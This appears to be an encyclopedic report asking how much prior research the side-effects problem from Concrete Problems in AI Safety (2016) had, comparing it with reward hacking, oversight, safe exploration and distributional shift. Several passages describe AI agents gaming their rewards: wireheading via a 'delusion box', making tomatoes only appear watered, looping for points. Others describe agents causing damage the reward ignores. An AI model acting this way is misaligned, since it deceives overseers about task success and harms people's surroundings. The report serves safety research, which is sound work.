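# Avoiding negative side effects: how little prior research the problem had in 2016

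## The five accident problems of 2016 and what counts as a precedent

Avoiding negative side effects is a research problem in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing unintended harm. An agent can complete its task and do damage along the way because the objective its designer wrote covers the task but leaves out most of the surroundings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists this first among five problems proposed to machine learning researchers. Some of the five already had a body of research. Whether side effects did too, perhaps under another name or in another field, depends on what counts as earlier work on the same problem.

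The paper appeared in June 2016. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, a machine learning research group; Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. Public discussion of AI accidents had mostly focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and the authors thought these scenarios led to imprecise speculation. They wanted problems that researchers could immediately run experiments on, using existing learning systems. Olah (2016) announced the paper on 22 June in a Google research blog post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and described the five problems as minor at the time but more important for future systems.

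Amodei and colleagues define an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a real AI system badly. A designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system does something harmful that nobody expected. They exclude harm caused by attackers who trick a system or people who use one as a weapon, and they treat privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI as related but separate subjects.

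### Agents and reward functions

Much of the paper uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. The system is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. Training pushes the agent towards the behaviour that collects the most reward over the long run.

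The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the current textbook form, with four parts:

- a set S of states
- a set A of actions
- a transition function P, which gives the probability of each possible next state once the present state and the action are known
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which returns a single number for the step from state s to state s′ by way of action a

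A state may describe every object in a room. The reward function maps that state to a single number, but its definition doesn't require the number to depend on every object.

### The five problems

Amodei and colleagues illustrate all five problems with a single fictional office-cleaning robot and sort the problems by where the design goes wrong.

Negative side effects and reward hacking both come from a wrong objective, so the harm would remain even if a cleaning robot learned perfectly from unlimited data. Knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way is a negative side effect. Reward hacking is earning the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot rewarded for detecting no mess might disable its own vision or cover the mess with something it cannot see through.

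Scalable oversight deals with an objective that the designer knows, or could at least check, but that is impractical to evaluate often. The robot should throw away a candy wrapper but put aside a lost cellphone. It could handle every such object correctly by asking the people in the office, but they would not want a robot that asked them so many questions.

Safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift concern problems in learning that can arise even when the objective is correct. A robot experimenting with ways to mop should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A robot trained in an office may have learned behavior that is dangerous on a factory floor.

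The five problems are sorted by cause, so the same broken vase could belong under any of them. It is a side effect if the robot's model of the room predicted the breakage and the reward function gave the robot no reason to avoid it. It is reward hacking if the robot broke the vase to earn reward for sweeping up the pieces. It is unsafe exploration if the robot pushed the vase to see what would happen, distributional shift if the robot trained in a building with nothing fragile in it, and insufficient oversight if the robot had too few chances to ask which objects people cared about. These distinctions matter in a search for precedents because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. For example, a method that prevents dangerous experiments does not help with a fully trained robot whose best plan involves breaking the vase.

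### The vase

Amodei and colleagues simplify the task when they discuss side effects in detail. An agent has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. Because the agent gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

Suppose the reward is 1 when the box arrives and 0 at every other step, and that a reward loses one per cent of its value for each step of delay, a common way to make agents prefer earlier rewards. The direct route, through the vase, takes 10 steps and is worth 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.904. The detour takes 12 steps and is worth about 0.886. Neither calculation includes the vase, so the agent prefers the direct route because it is two steps shorter. A much smaller difference would have had the same effect, so an objective of this kind can favour a major disruption for a tiny gain in the task.

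A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can fix this particular case. A penalty of 0.1 for breaking it lowers the direct route to about 0.81, below the detour. But the agent might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and the list has no obvious end. Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can identify and penalize every such disruption, and when they first introduce the problem they ask whether one can prevent the damage "without manually specifying everything the robot should not disturb". Most of the difficulty comes from that condition, because without it a designer could keep adding penalties to the list.

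People routinely avoid harmful side effects without being told to. In a conversation with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published in August 2016 (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*), Amodei gave the example of parents who take care not to run anyone over while driving their children to school. He attributed this to common sense, which the machine learning systems of 2016 lacked.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes that a designer who formalizes "perform task X" usually wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". It also offers a second wording, in which the agent performs the task but avoids side effects "to the extent possible". This differs slightly from the first because a constraint rules out some outcomes, whereas asking for as little disturbance as the task allows permits a trade-off between the task and its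 side effects. Neither wording was yet an objective that could be given to an agent, because nobody had defined "common-sense constraints" or "side effects".

Amodei and colleagues consider the objection that side effects are not a general problem, because each designer is responsible for getting the objective right for a particular task. They reply that side effects can be similar even when tasks have little else in common. Knocking over furniture is bad for both a painting robot and a cleaning robot, so a solution for one might work for the other. They add that side effects should be harmful on average, since people have already arranged much of the world to their liking and a disturbance is more likely to spoil that arrangement than improve it. Both points are plausible, but the paper only suggests experiments and reports none to support them. If the points are wrong, side effects are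 many small problems rather than one general problem, and it makes little sense to ask who studied it first.

### Translation or discovery

If a problem is general, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" may have either translated it or discovered it. The paper translated the problem if another research community was already studying it and the paper restated it in the vocabulary of machine learning. It discovered the problem if no research community had yet taken it up, meaning that no group of researchers treated it as theirs, compared methods for it and built on one another's results. A problem can count as discovered even if someone had noticed it before. An earlier paper that stated the problem clearly but that nobody built on is therefore an awkward case, because there was something to translate but no research community studying the problem.

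Amodei's own account is consistent with both descriptions. In the conversation with Baum that Conn published, he said he had found relevant work scattered across largely unrelated parts of machine learning, much of it tied to particular applications. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came from outside machine learning and warned about AI systems more intelligent than people. He saw room between the two for principled work on systems that existed or soon would. He added that many of the long-term worries could count as instances of the paper's problems, particularly side effects and reward hacking, in an extremely powerful system.

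Some of the authors also had personal ties to the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that already had risks from advanced AI among its causes. Karnofsky (2016), in a short notice with the same title as the paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, mentions that four of them were friends and technical advisors of the organization. So the authors had every opportunity to translate, but that is weak evidence that they did. Showing it requires an earlier text that contains the problem and a way to tell whether it is the same problem.

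### Four kinds of precedent

Earlier work can count as a precedent in at least four ways. It may name the problem, state it in other words, supply a tool for it, or pose an analogous problem. These categories are original to this report, but Amodei and colleagues' discussion of the other four problems contains a clear example of each.

Safe exploration already went by that name in 2016, so a newcomer could find the field by searching for the term. Researchers had written papers on how a learning agent can avoid catastrophic experiments, and Javier García and Fernando Fernández, among others, had surveyed them, in their case in 2015. Some of the methods aim for good performance in the worst case instead of the usual high average reward, and others confine the agent to states from which it can recover.

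Goodhart's law shows that a problem can already have been described in different terms. Economists use it to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues apply it to reward hacking. Suppose a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach the more it cleans, and a designer rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then pour bleach down the drain to earn more reward. Replacing "target" with "reward function" is enough to turn the economists' version into this one.

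Econometrics provides an example of a tool for distributional shift, the problem that a model that fits its training data may fail on data of another kind. Econometricians had long worked with models that specify only part of how the data arise. In the simplest case, one assumes that an outcome y equals a weighted sum of the inputs x plus some noise v, and that the noise averages zero whatever the inputs are. This is enough to determine the weights, without knowing anything else about the noise. The same weights give the smallest squared error even if the mix of inputs changes later, because the assumption holds for each value of x, not just for the mix in the training data. The generalized method of moments extends the idea to many other models. It is useful against distributional shift, although the people who developed it were not asking how an office robot would behave in a factory.

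A footnote on hierarchical reinforcement learning gives the example of an analogous problem. A top-level agent splits its task among sub-agents and designs a reward signal for each. The sub-agents may then act in ways that do not serve the top-level agent's real goals, much as the top-level agent may fail to serve the goals of the people who built it. Amodei and colleagues call the analogy intriguing and suggest that it may be fruitful, a modest claim that is probably right.

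The hardest distinction to draw is between an analogy and the same problem in other words. A reasonable test is whether a full solution to the earlier problem would, after a change of vocabulary, also solve the later one. Goodhart's law passes this test, at least for the part of reward hacking that it describes, because anyone who knew how to choose measures that stay reliable when they become targets could choose rewards the same way. The hierarchical case does less well. The top-level agent can check its sub-agents against its own reward function, but the designer of a cleaning robot has only an informal idea of a clean and undamaged office, so a solution that relied on having such a function would not carry over.

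How new the problem of side effects looks depends heavily on which of these kinds of precedent one accepts. Someone who counts only problems named within machine learning will see many problems as new, including some that another field has known for decades under a different term. If any analogy counts, hardly anything is new. The vase reminded Baum of the genie who grants a wish exactly as spoken, and by that standard storytellers described the problem long before computer scientists did. An old method may be able to answer a new question, but that does not show that anyone had asked the question, and the method may need as an input the very thing the question asks for. The charge of translation therefore holds only if the earlier work contains the problem itself, under its own name or another, including the demand that the designer should not have to list every side effect to avoid.

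## The case that side effects had the least prior research

According to Amodei and colleagues, safe exploration and distributional shift had a "sizable body of prior work" in 2016. They called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of the five problems and thought a full review of distributional shift would need its own paper. They had found less work on side effects and reward hacking, and the same was true "to a lesser extent" of scalable oversight. For these three, they aimed mainly to define the problem more clearly and suggest approaches they had not fully worked out.

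"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes both side effects and reward hacking as having received "so little study". It never says that side effects had received less than reward hacking, so the claim that they had the least prior research needs a separate argument.

The people who announced the paper put less emphasis on how new the problems were. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), posted on 21 June, Christiano and Greg Brockman wrote that "many of the problems are not new", without saying which. Olah wrote a day later that machine learning researchers had "already thought quite a bit about most of these problems". There were five problems, so "most" means at least three and leaves at most two exceptions. Safe exploration and distributional shift are clearly among the three, and scalable oversight is probably the third, since the paper reports a milder shortage of prior research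 on it. The exceptions would then be reward hacking and side effects. This inference relies somewhat on the word "most" in a blog post, but it agrees with the paper.

Reward hacking was related to an older problem called wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its reward, for example by altering the sensor that counts its score. Christiano and Brockman's announcement includes the word in its heading for reward hacking. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, described reward hacking as "also known as wireheading", although the paper treats wireheading as only one form of it. Neither announcement gives an older name for side effects. Krakovna, who had commented on the paper before it appeared, came closest when she listed as one of the key challenges specifying what it means for an agent to have "a low impact on the environment".

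In his conversation with Baum, which Conn published, Amodei said that machine learning researchers had worked on safe exploration "a lot" and that the paper mostly summarized their work. He did not say this about side effects or the other three problems, so his remarks are poor evidence that side effects had the least prior research.

### Counting the references

The number of distinct works that Amodei and colleagues cite in their section on each problem is a rough measure of how much prior research it had. The figures below come from the July 2016 version of the paper and include works cited in footnotes.

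| Problem | Distinct works cited | The authors' description of earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | 12 | Less than for the learning problems |
| Reward hacking | 26 | Less than for the learning problems, and mostly theoretical |
| Scalable oversight | 10 | Somewhat less than for the learning problems |
| Safe exploration | 17 | Sizable, "arguably the most studied" |
| Distributional shift | 63 | Sizable, too large to review in full |

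By number of works cited, scalable oversight would rank last, with two fewer than side effects. Safe exploration would also rank below reward hacking, although the authors considered safe exploration the most studied problem of all. They cited few works on it because they kept their own account short and referred readers to two surveys, the one by García and Fernández and a 2014 one by Martin Pecka and Tomas Svoboda, so two of the 17 references represent a whole literature.

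Many of the other references have little to do with the problem they are cited for. The 26 for reward hacking include a recording of someone running arbitrary code inside the game Super Mario World. The 63 for distributional shift include a handbook chapter called "Networks and economic life", which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites, apparently by mistake, in support of an econometric method.

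The counts also depend on which research the six authors happened to know. Steinhardt and Amodei had both done research that bears on distributional shift, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites it. The count for side effects also misses a 1994 paper on AI planning that bears directly on harm avoidance, because "Concrete Problems" mentions it in a section on related efforts near the end.

### The twelve works cited for side effects

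The kind of work cited is more informative than the number. Only one of the twelve works states the problem of side effects, a 2012 forum post by Stuart Armstrong that Amodei and colleagues say informally discusses "a version of this problem". Another is the 1969 paper in which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised the frame problem, a difficulty in describing actions logically. Amodei and colleagues cite it as an analogy, remarking in a footnote that side effects seem related to the frame problem. The other ten works supply tools, and three of them also appear in the section on another problem.

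Four of the tools come from control theory and operations research. Reachability analysis is used to optimize performance while ensuring that a known cautious policy (a rule for choosing actions) can always bring the system back to a safe region. The two papers on robust policies deal with an agent whose designer is unsure of the transition probabilities. Amodei and colleagues wanted to borrow from both lines of research to start with a policy that has few side effects and then improve its performance. But someone must first specify which region is safe or which policy has few side effects, and that is much of what the designer of a cleaning robot doesn't know.

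A fifth work surveys transfer learning, in which an agent reuses what it learned on one task on another. Researchers had already transferred knowledge of how an environment behaves. Amodei and colleagues suggested transferring a learned penalty for side effects instead. They called the isolation of side effects "the novelty" in this proposal, which is the closest they come in that section to claiming something new.

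Two further works concern empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's choice of actions can determine its future state. It is defined as the maximum possible mutual information between the agent's future actions and its future state, where mutual information is how much, in bits, knowing the actions tells one about the state. An agent locked in a small room has more empowerment if it holds the key. Researchers had often used empowerment as a reward, because an agent that seeks it will do interesting things, such as picking up keys, without any other goal. Amodei and colleagues instead considered penalizing empowerment, so that the agent would avoid positions from which it could easily do damage.

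"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" recognized that empowerment was unsuitable as it stood, because it measures how precisely an agent can control its environment rather than how much damage the agent does. An agent that can press or not press a button that cuts the power to a million houses has two options, so its empowerment from the button is at most log₂ 2, or 1 bit. An agent with 1,024 possible actions has 10 bits of empowerment if a bystander writes down whichever one it takes, even though its only certain effect is the note. A penalty on empowerment could even encourage an agent to destroy a vase in order to remove the option of breaking it later.

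The last three works date from 2016, so they were barely prior research. One introduces cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent and a person work together towards the person's goals. The other two study how to build an agent that people can interrupt or shut down, which the authors call an interesting problem in its own right.

The cooperative approach is the hardest of the ten to classify. An agent that fully understood what people want would know not to break the vase, so a complete solution to the cooperative problem would also solve side effects. It would solve most of the other problems too, which suggests that the approach addresses a much larger problem. Side effects were appealing as a separate problem because an agent might avoid most damage without such complete knowledge. Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems were still a long way from modeling people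 well enough to avoid undesired side effects in general.

Economists' work on externalities is better classed as an analogy to the side effects problem than as prior research on it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding "negative externalities", the economists' term for costs that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it, but gives no reference. Economists had studied externalities for decades, and one could argue that they had studied side effects under another name, just as Goodhart's law describes reward hacking. Their remedies are hard to apply to robots, though. A tax equal to the damage makes a factory owner take pollution into account, but the regulator has to know which pollutants to tax and by how much. A robot's designer who knew the equivalent facts about an office could solve the problem by writing them into the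 reward function.

### What reward hacking and oversight had

The section on reward hacking also cites many tools, but ten of its 26 works deal with reward hacking or a form of it, and seven of those are on wireheading. In a 2011 paper, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent distort its own perceptions. Standard reinforcement learning agents use the box to make their reward appear high and neglect the task in the outside world. Bill Hibbard, Daniel Dewey, and Tom Everitt with Marcus Hutter each proposed changes to reinforcement learning that would prevent some kinds of wireheading. Someone new to the problem in 2016 therefore had a model of the failure and several competing fixes to compare.

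Another of the ten is Charles Goodhart's work on monetary management, the source of Goodhart's law. The remaining two deal with feedback loops in deployed machine learning systems, especially those that place advertisements. Suppose a system shows popular advertisements in larger type. People then click on them more, which makes them seem even more popular, so an advertisement that was briefly popular can become permanently dominant. The designer meant clicks to show which advertisements were useful, but the system's choice of type size has made clicks a poor guide. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a special case of Goodhart's law.

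Reward hacking also had recorded cases. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites experiments in which genetic algorithms, programs that improve a design by repeated variation and selection, met their formal goal in unintended ways. In one experiment, a circuit meant to keep time evolved into a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. The paper also notes that reinforcement learning agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games. Its section on side effects includes no recorded case from a real or simulated system, only imagined examples involving vases, sockets and walls.

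Scalable oversight is a closer contender for the problem with the least prior research. Its central proposal, reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time, came largely from an informal essay by one of the paper's authors. But machine learning already had a large field, semi-supervised learning, on learning when most examples lack the correct answer. It also had distant supervision, in which people give a system rough hints instead of individual answers. They might tell a language program that the average sentence contains at least one noun, or write rules that each produce many unreliable labels. In 2014, Christian Daniel and others had also studied a version of the oversight problem for robots, with direct human feedback as the reward.

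These methods don't transfer to agents automatically. Many of them assume that each example is independent of the last, whereas an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Still, both problems involve learning the right answer when it is hard to obtain, so a good part of any solution would carry over. By contrast, the twelve works on side effects mostly addressed other questions.

The experiments that Amodei and colleagues proposed also suggest that side effects had the least prior research. For oversight, a researcher could take an existing Atari game or pole-balancing task and reveal the reward in a random 10 per cent of episodes. For reward hacking, they recommended more realistic versions of the delusion box. Safe exploration had helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations, and distributional shift had standard speech datasets. For side effects, their first suggestion was to build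 a toy environment with a block to move and many vases in the way, arranged differently in every episode. They thought some existing environments with rooms, keys and lava might also work, but Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende had used those to study empowerment.

### Whether reward hacking was just as neglected

Even so, side effects may not have had the least prior research, because mainstream machine learning had hardly studied reward hacking either. None of the seven works on wireheading in the bibliography had appeared at a large machine learning conference. Two appeared at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, a small specialist field concerned with machines of broadly human ability, and a third appeared in that field's journal. Of the rest, one was a symposium paper, one came out in a journal of experimental and theoretical AI, and two were manuscripts from 2016. Goodhart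 was an economist, and the engineers who evolved the odd circuits were not studying learning agents. Amodei and colleagues describe the focus of earlier research on reward hacking as "predominantly theoretical".

The remaining research, on advertising, was published by Léon Bottou and others in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2013, so reward hacking had at least one paper in a central journal of the field. But a feedback loop between type size and clicks is very different from a robot that covers its own camera. If only mainstream machine learning counts, the two problems differ by a couple of papers on a special case, and it would be fairer to call them equally neglected.

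The difference is larger if specialist research is counted, as it should be. A few researchers had defined wireheading as a failure, shown how it would arise in a standard agent and published competing ways to prevent it, which is how a research community begins. Side effects had only an informal post. Reward hacking was therefore ahead by one small literature, a far smaller gap than the one between either problem and safe exploration.

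Later tests make it hard to argue that research on wireheading should count for both side effects and reward hacking, even though both problems begin with a wrong objective. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, introduced a set of small grid-based environments, with separate ones for side effects and for reward gaming, its term for reward hacking. Each environment has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaved as intended, so an agent can earn a high reward and still score badly on this measure. Neither of the two learning agents tested solved the environments satisfactorily.

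In the side effects environment, an agent has to push a box on the way to a goal, and some pushes cannot be undone. One of the reward environments is a boat race in which an agent can collect reward by looping over the same arrows without completing a lap. In another, the agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make them all appear watered, much like the delusion box. A method that stopped an agent from fooling its own sensors would not prevent irreversible pushes, because the agent pushing the box observes its environment correctly and earns its reward legitimately. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which returns to these environments with language model agents, still keeps the side effects and reward tests separate.

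### Signs from after 2016

The problems also developed at different speeds after the paper made them known. In January 2017, Amodei gave a talk on safety research with OpenAI Universe, a platform for training agents on games and other software. The slides, *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (2017), list all five problems and include video demonstrations of reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift, but none of side effects or scalable oversight. The talk may only have covered what was easiest to film on one platform, and it isn't direct evidence about research before 2016. Still, the choice of demonstrations fits the earlier pattern, in which people could point to reward hacking in working systems but had to imagine side effects.

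A survey of the field is a better check because its authors had no part in the 2016 paper. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) still called the topic "emerging". Of the nine works they cite to show that it was attracting attention, one is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", seven came later and only one is earlier.

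The survey covers recent methods, so its list can be expected to favour recent work. But its definition of a side effect is broad enough to have let in more old research, because it includes harm that occurs when an agent misunderstands its surroundings, even if its objective is sound. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. Amodei and colleagues would probably have put that accident under distributional shift, where they found plenty of earlier research. Even with these cases included, the only work listed from before 2016 is a 2012 paper by Hibbard, who also researched wireheading.

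## Why machine learning had not studied the problem

At least four things could explain why machine learning researchers had written so little about side effects. Amodei and colleagues proposed that the researchers' test environments were simple. Models also often had no way to represent the damage, an explanation planning researchers later proposed for their own field. The other two explanations are inferences from how people worked. Researchers left the choice of objective to whoever was building the system, and engineers repaired the damage themselves as it came up.

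### Simple environments

Amodei and colleagues argued that complex surroundings give an agent far more chances to cause side effects, and that dangerous reward hacking may require a fairly capable agent. They wrote that this "may explain" why researchers had paid both problems so little attention, and they expected both to matter more as agents moved into richer settings.

The most popular benchmark of the period fits this explanation. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, into a common test for learning agents. The agent sees the screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Its reward at each step is typically the change in score, and researchers judge it by its average score over many plays. Hundreds of papers had used the benchmark by 2017, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*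 (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017).

Side effects hardly matter in these games. In Seaquest, the agent rescues swimmers and has to surface before it runs out of air. Nobody lives in the sea or owns anything in it, and each new episode resets the game to its initial state. Destroying everything on the screen therefore does no lasting harm, and it counts as good play if it raises the score.

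The score could still miss something that people cared about. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can get its best score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what human players would consider the main goal. Bellemare and colleagues let researchers cap the length of an episode partly because an agent playing Tennis could make it last forever by refusing to serve. But these agents fail at the task itself without disturbing its surroundings, so their behavior is closer to reward hacking than to a side effect. This may be one reason why researchers had recorded cases of reward hacking in games but none of side effects.

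Later experiments suggest that side effects can occur even in small environments. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a grid world on Conway's Game of Life, in which three short rules determine whether each cell lives or dies. The agent gets three points for each living cell it adds to a marked area and one point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns earn no points but are easily disrupted. A separate safety score compares the green cells with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Agents trained with a standard algorithm performed the task well but caused large side effects.

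SafeLife's test boards have 676 cells and the Atari console has 1,024 bits of working memory, so the two are not vastly different in size. A vase that is either whole or broken needs only one bit. SafeLife differs from the Atari benchmark mainly because it contains things that the reward ignores and a second score that counts them. Wainwright and Eckersley deliberately chose rules with complicated consequences, so their results don't show that complexity is irrelevant. But DeepMind's 2017 box-pushing environment was much simpler and could have run on older computers. Researchers chose their own test environments, so their failure to include something like a vase still needs an explanation.

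### No symbols for the damage

Classical planning is the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions from a logical description of the world, called a domain. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues called underspecified objectives "an overlooked topic" in the classical planning literature. They suggested that this may be because people usually write domains by hand for a specific task. Such domains often lack the symbols to represent many side effects.

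A small example in STRIPS, a standard form of planning problem, shows what this means. A STRIPS domain contains a set of propositions, and a state is the set of propositions that are currently true. Each action has preconditions, a list of propositions that it makes true and a list that it makes false. Everything else stays as it was. Moving a box across a room might look like this:

- **Propositions:** robot-left, robot-right, box-left, box-right
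- **Initial state:** robot-left, box-left
- **Goal:** box-right
- **Action "push":** requires robot-left and box-left, makes both false, and makes robot-right and box-right true

The planner returns a plan with one action, "push". If a vase stands in the way in the real room, the plan will break it, but no state in the domain contains a vase, whole or broken. So the planner cannot avoid the damage, and a researcher who checks the plan against the domain will not find it.

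Now suppose the designer adds a fifth proposition, vase-intact, which "push" makes false, and a two-action detour that leaves it true. The goal is still only box-right, so a planner built to find short plans still chooses "push" and breaks the vase. But the domain now includes a change that isn't part of the goal, so the designer can at least state the problem.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise add in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that people had often developed the domain and the goal together, so the goal tended to cover exactly the parts of the modeled world that were supposed to change. Writing the domain by hand may also have forced designers to think about what a robot might hit. Standard planning benchmarks assume that goals are complete, so comparing planners on them would not have revealed this kind of failure.

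Experiments by Klassen and colleagues partly test their own explanation. They adapted three domains from the International Planning Competition and gave them to an ordinary planner. Every plan made at least 5 changes that were not part of its goal, and some made 14. Most plans left every goal listed for other agents achievable, so many of these changes may have been harmless. The researchers had also picked domains in which agents could interfere with each other. Still, it seems that some competition domains needed only modest changes to show side effects, and missing symbols cannot explain why nobody had looked for side effects there.

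Planning researchers had also done some work on incomplete objectives. In 2012, Tuan Nguyen and others proposed that a planner with incomplete knowledge of a user's preferences should generate a diverse set of plans and let the user pick one. Klassen and colleagues observe that a user who knows things the model leaves out might pick a plan that avoids a side effect the model cannot represent.

Whether this explanation applies to a machine learning agent depends on what the agent observes. An agent that receives a short list of features chosen by its designer can miss side effects that the list leaves out, just as a planner can. An agent that learns from images doesn't have this limitation, because a broken vase changes the pixels even if nobody has listed the vase as a feature. Some of the best-known agents of 2016 played Atari games from images, so the neglect of side effects must have had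 another cause in their case.

### The objective as the designer's job

Reinforcement learning researchers mostly studied how to maximize a reward function, not how to choose one. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that researchers typically assume the reward function is given, and that the whole field rests on the idea that this function is the best definition of a task. Little had changed by 2021, when Knox, Allievi and colleagues published *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They counted only four paragraphs on designing a reward without a given measure of performance in the 2018 edition of the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto.

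Even research on "reward design" can take the objective as given. In the framework of *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a teacher replaces an original reward function with one that helps the agent learn faster. Research on this approach goes back to the 1990s. The teacher starts with the original function and a target policy, so someone has already decided what good behavior is. If the original reward doesn't penalize breaking the vase and the target policy doesn't avoid it, the agent will learn to break the vase sooner under a successful redesign.

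If choosing the objective is the designer's job, then a broken vase is the designer's mistake, not a research topic. Amodei and colleagues answered this view by arguing that side effects are similar across tasks. They gave a parallel reply for reward hacking, arguing that wrong objectives have general causes, such as goals that an agent can only partly observe, and do not just reflect individual designers' incompetence. Research on those causes could then help many designers.

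The driving research supports part of this reply. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications and judged that 13 of them rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying near the center of the lane, instead of only the outcomes people want. One penalized changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Individual incompetence is a poor explanation for similar mistakes by so many researchers. But all 19 publications are about driving, so they don't show that side effects are similar across tasks, as a general solution would need them to be.

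There is good documentary evidence that researchers took the reward as given. The claim that this kept them from studying side effects is an inference, but a remark by Wainwright and Eckersley makes it more plausible. They observed that research on what reinforcement learning agents can do was mostly separate from safety, except where a safety problem prevented the agent from completing its task. For example, a robot that wrecks itself while exploring cannot finish learning, so its designers have to deal with safe exploration. But if a robot delivering a box breaks a vase on the way, it can still complete the delivery, and its reward will not reflect the damage.

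### Costs set by hand

People who built robots did have to care about what the robots hit, and a common solution was to penalize collisions. Abbeel and Ng reported, from their own work on robots and conversations with engineers, that people often adjusted a reward function by hand until they got the behavior they wanted. The practice was still common in 2021. Researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the rewards for eight driving publications, and all eight had involved some form of trial and error. The researchers started with a weighted sum of terms and revised it until the agent drove acceptably.

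A single penalty of this kind can prevent many side effects, including some the designer didn't anticipate. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every meter it travels and 20 for touching an obstacle. It will detour up to 20 meters to avoid a chair, and also to avoid a vase that nobody mentioned if its sensors register the vase as an obstacle. However, it will detour just as far to avoid an empty cardboard box, and the penalty doesn't stop it from scratching the floor or leaving a door open.

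Trial and error can deal with the scratched floor too, if the designer notices it and adds another term to the reward function. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers would probably have found any catastrophic loopholes in the driving rewards this way and removed them. But only one of the ten papers they studied most closely thoroughly described its reward function and the other settings that defined the learning problem. An engineer could therefore discover and fix a side effect without leaving a record for other researchers to build on.

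This approach works less well once the robot leaves the places where its designer tested it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes designers who make sure that a reward works in the training scenarios they thought of. The agent then meets a new type of terrain, where the same reward leads to undesired behavior. A self-driving car's reward has to encourage the right behavior in every environment the car will encounter in its lifetime (*Assisted Robust Reward Design*, 2021), and no designer can test all of them.

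### Preferences learned from demonstrations

Apprenticeship learning replaces much of the hand-tuning of reward functions with examples. Abbeel and Ng could demonstrate good driving but did not believe they could write a reward function for it, because that would require exact weights for keeping a safe distance, avoiding pedestrians, staying in lane and so on.

Their method describes each state s by a list of k features, φ(s), such as whether the car has just hit another. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. For any policy π, one can calculate the total of each feature that the agent should expect to encounter, with later steps discounted by a factor γ:

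μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). Two policies with the same μ are equally good under any weights, so the agent can match the demonstrator's performance without knowing the weights. The algorithm finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every earlier policy by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats. It stops when no choice of weights gives the demonstrator more than a negligible advantage.

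Abbeel and Ng tested this in a driving simulator with 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After a two-minute demonstration of careful driving, the algorithm assigned a weight of −0.077 to collisions and −0.044 to driving off the left side of the road, though nobody had specified a penalty for either. When the demonstrator instead hit as many cars as possible, the weight for collisions was +0.234. Demonstrations can evidently convey unstated preferences, including bad ones.

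Demonstrations cannot convey a preference about something the features leave out. For example, a demonstrator might always take the left of two equally long routes across a room to avoid a vase on the right. If the features record only the time taken and whether the box arrived, both routes have the same feature expectations μ, so the algorithm has no reason to prefer the left. Abbeel and Ng prove that when the features cannot fully express the true reward, the agent's shortfall is at most proportional to the largest error this causes at any state. This guarantee is reassuring if the features omit something minor, but weak if they omit a serious harm.

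More features would help, and a separate feature for every combination of state and action would let the method represent any reward function. But a room with 30 breakable objects has 2³⁰, or over a billion, combinations of whole and broken objects. The number of demonstrations that Abbeel and Ng prove sufficient grows slightly faster than the number of features. Using one feature per object reduces the billion to 30, but then somebody has to list the objects, which the 2016 problem was meant to avoid. Abbeel and Ng left constructing features automatically to future research. Their method only finds weights for features that a designer has already listed, so it doesn't address the hardest side effects, which are those the designer never thought to list.

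### Evidence that could separate the explanations

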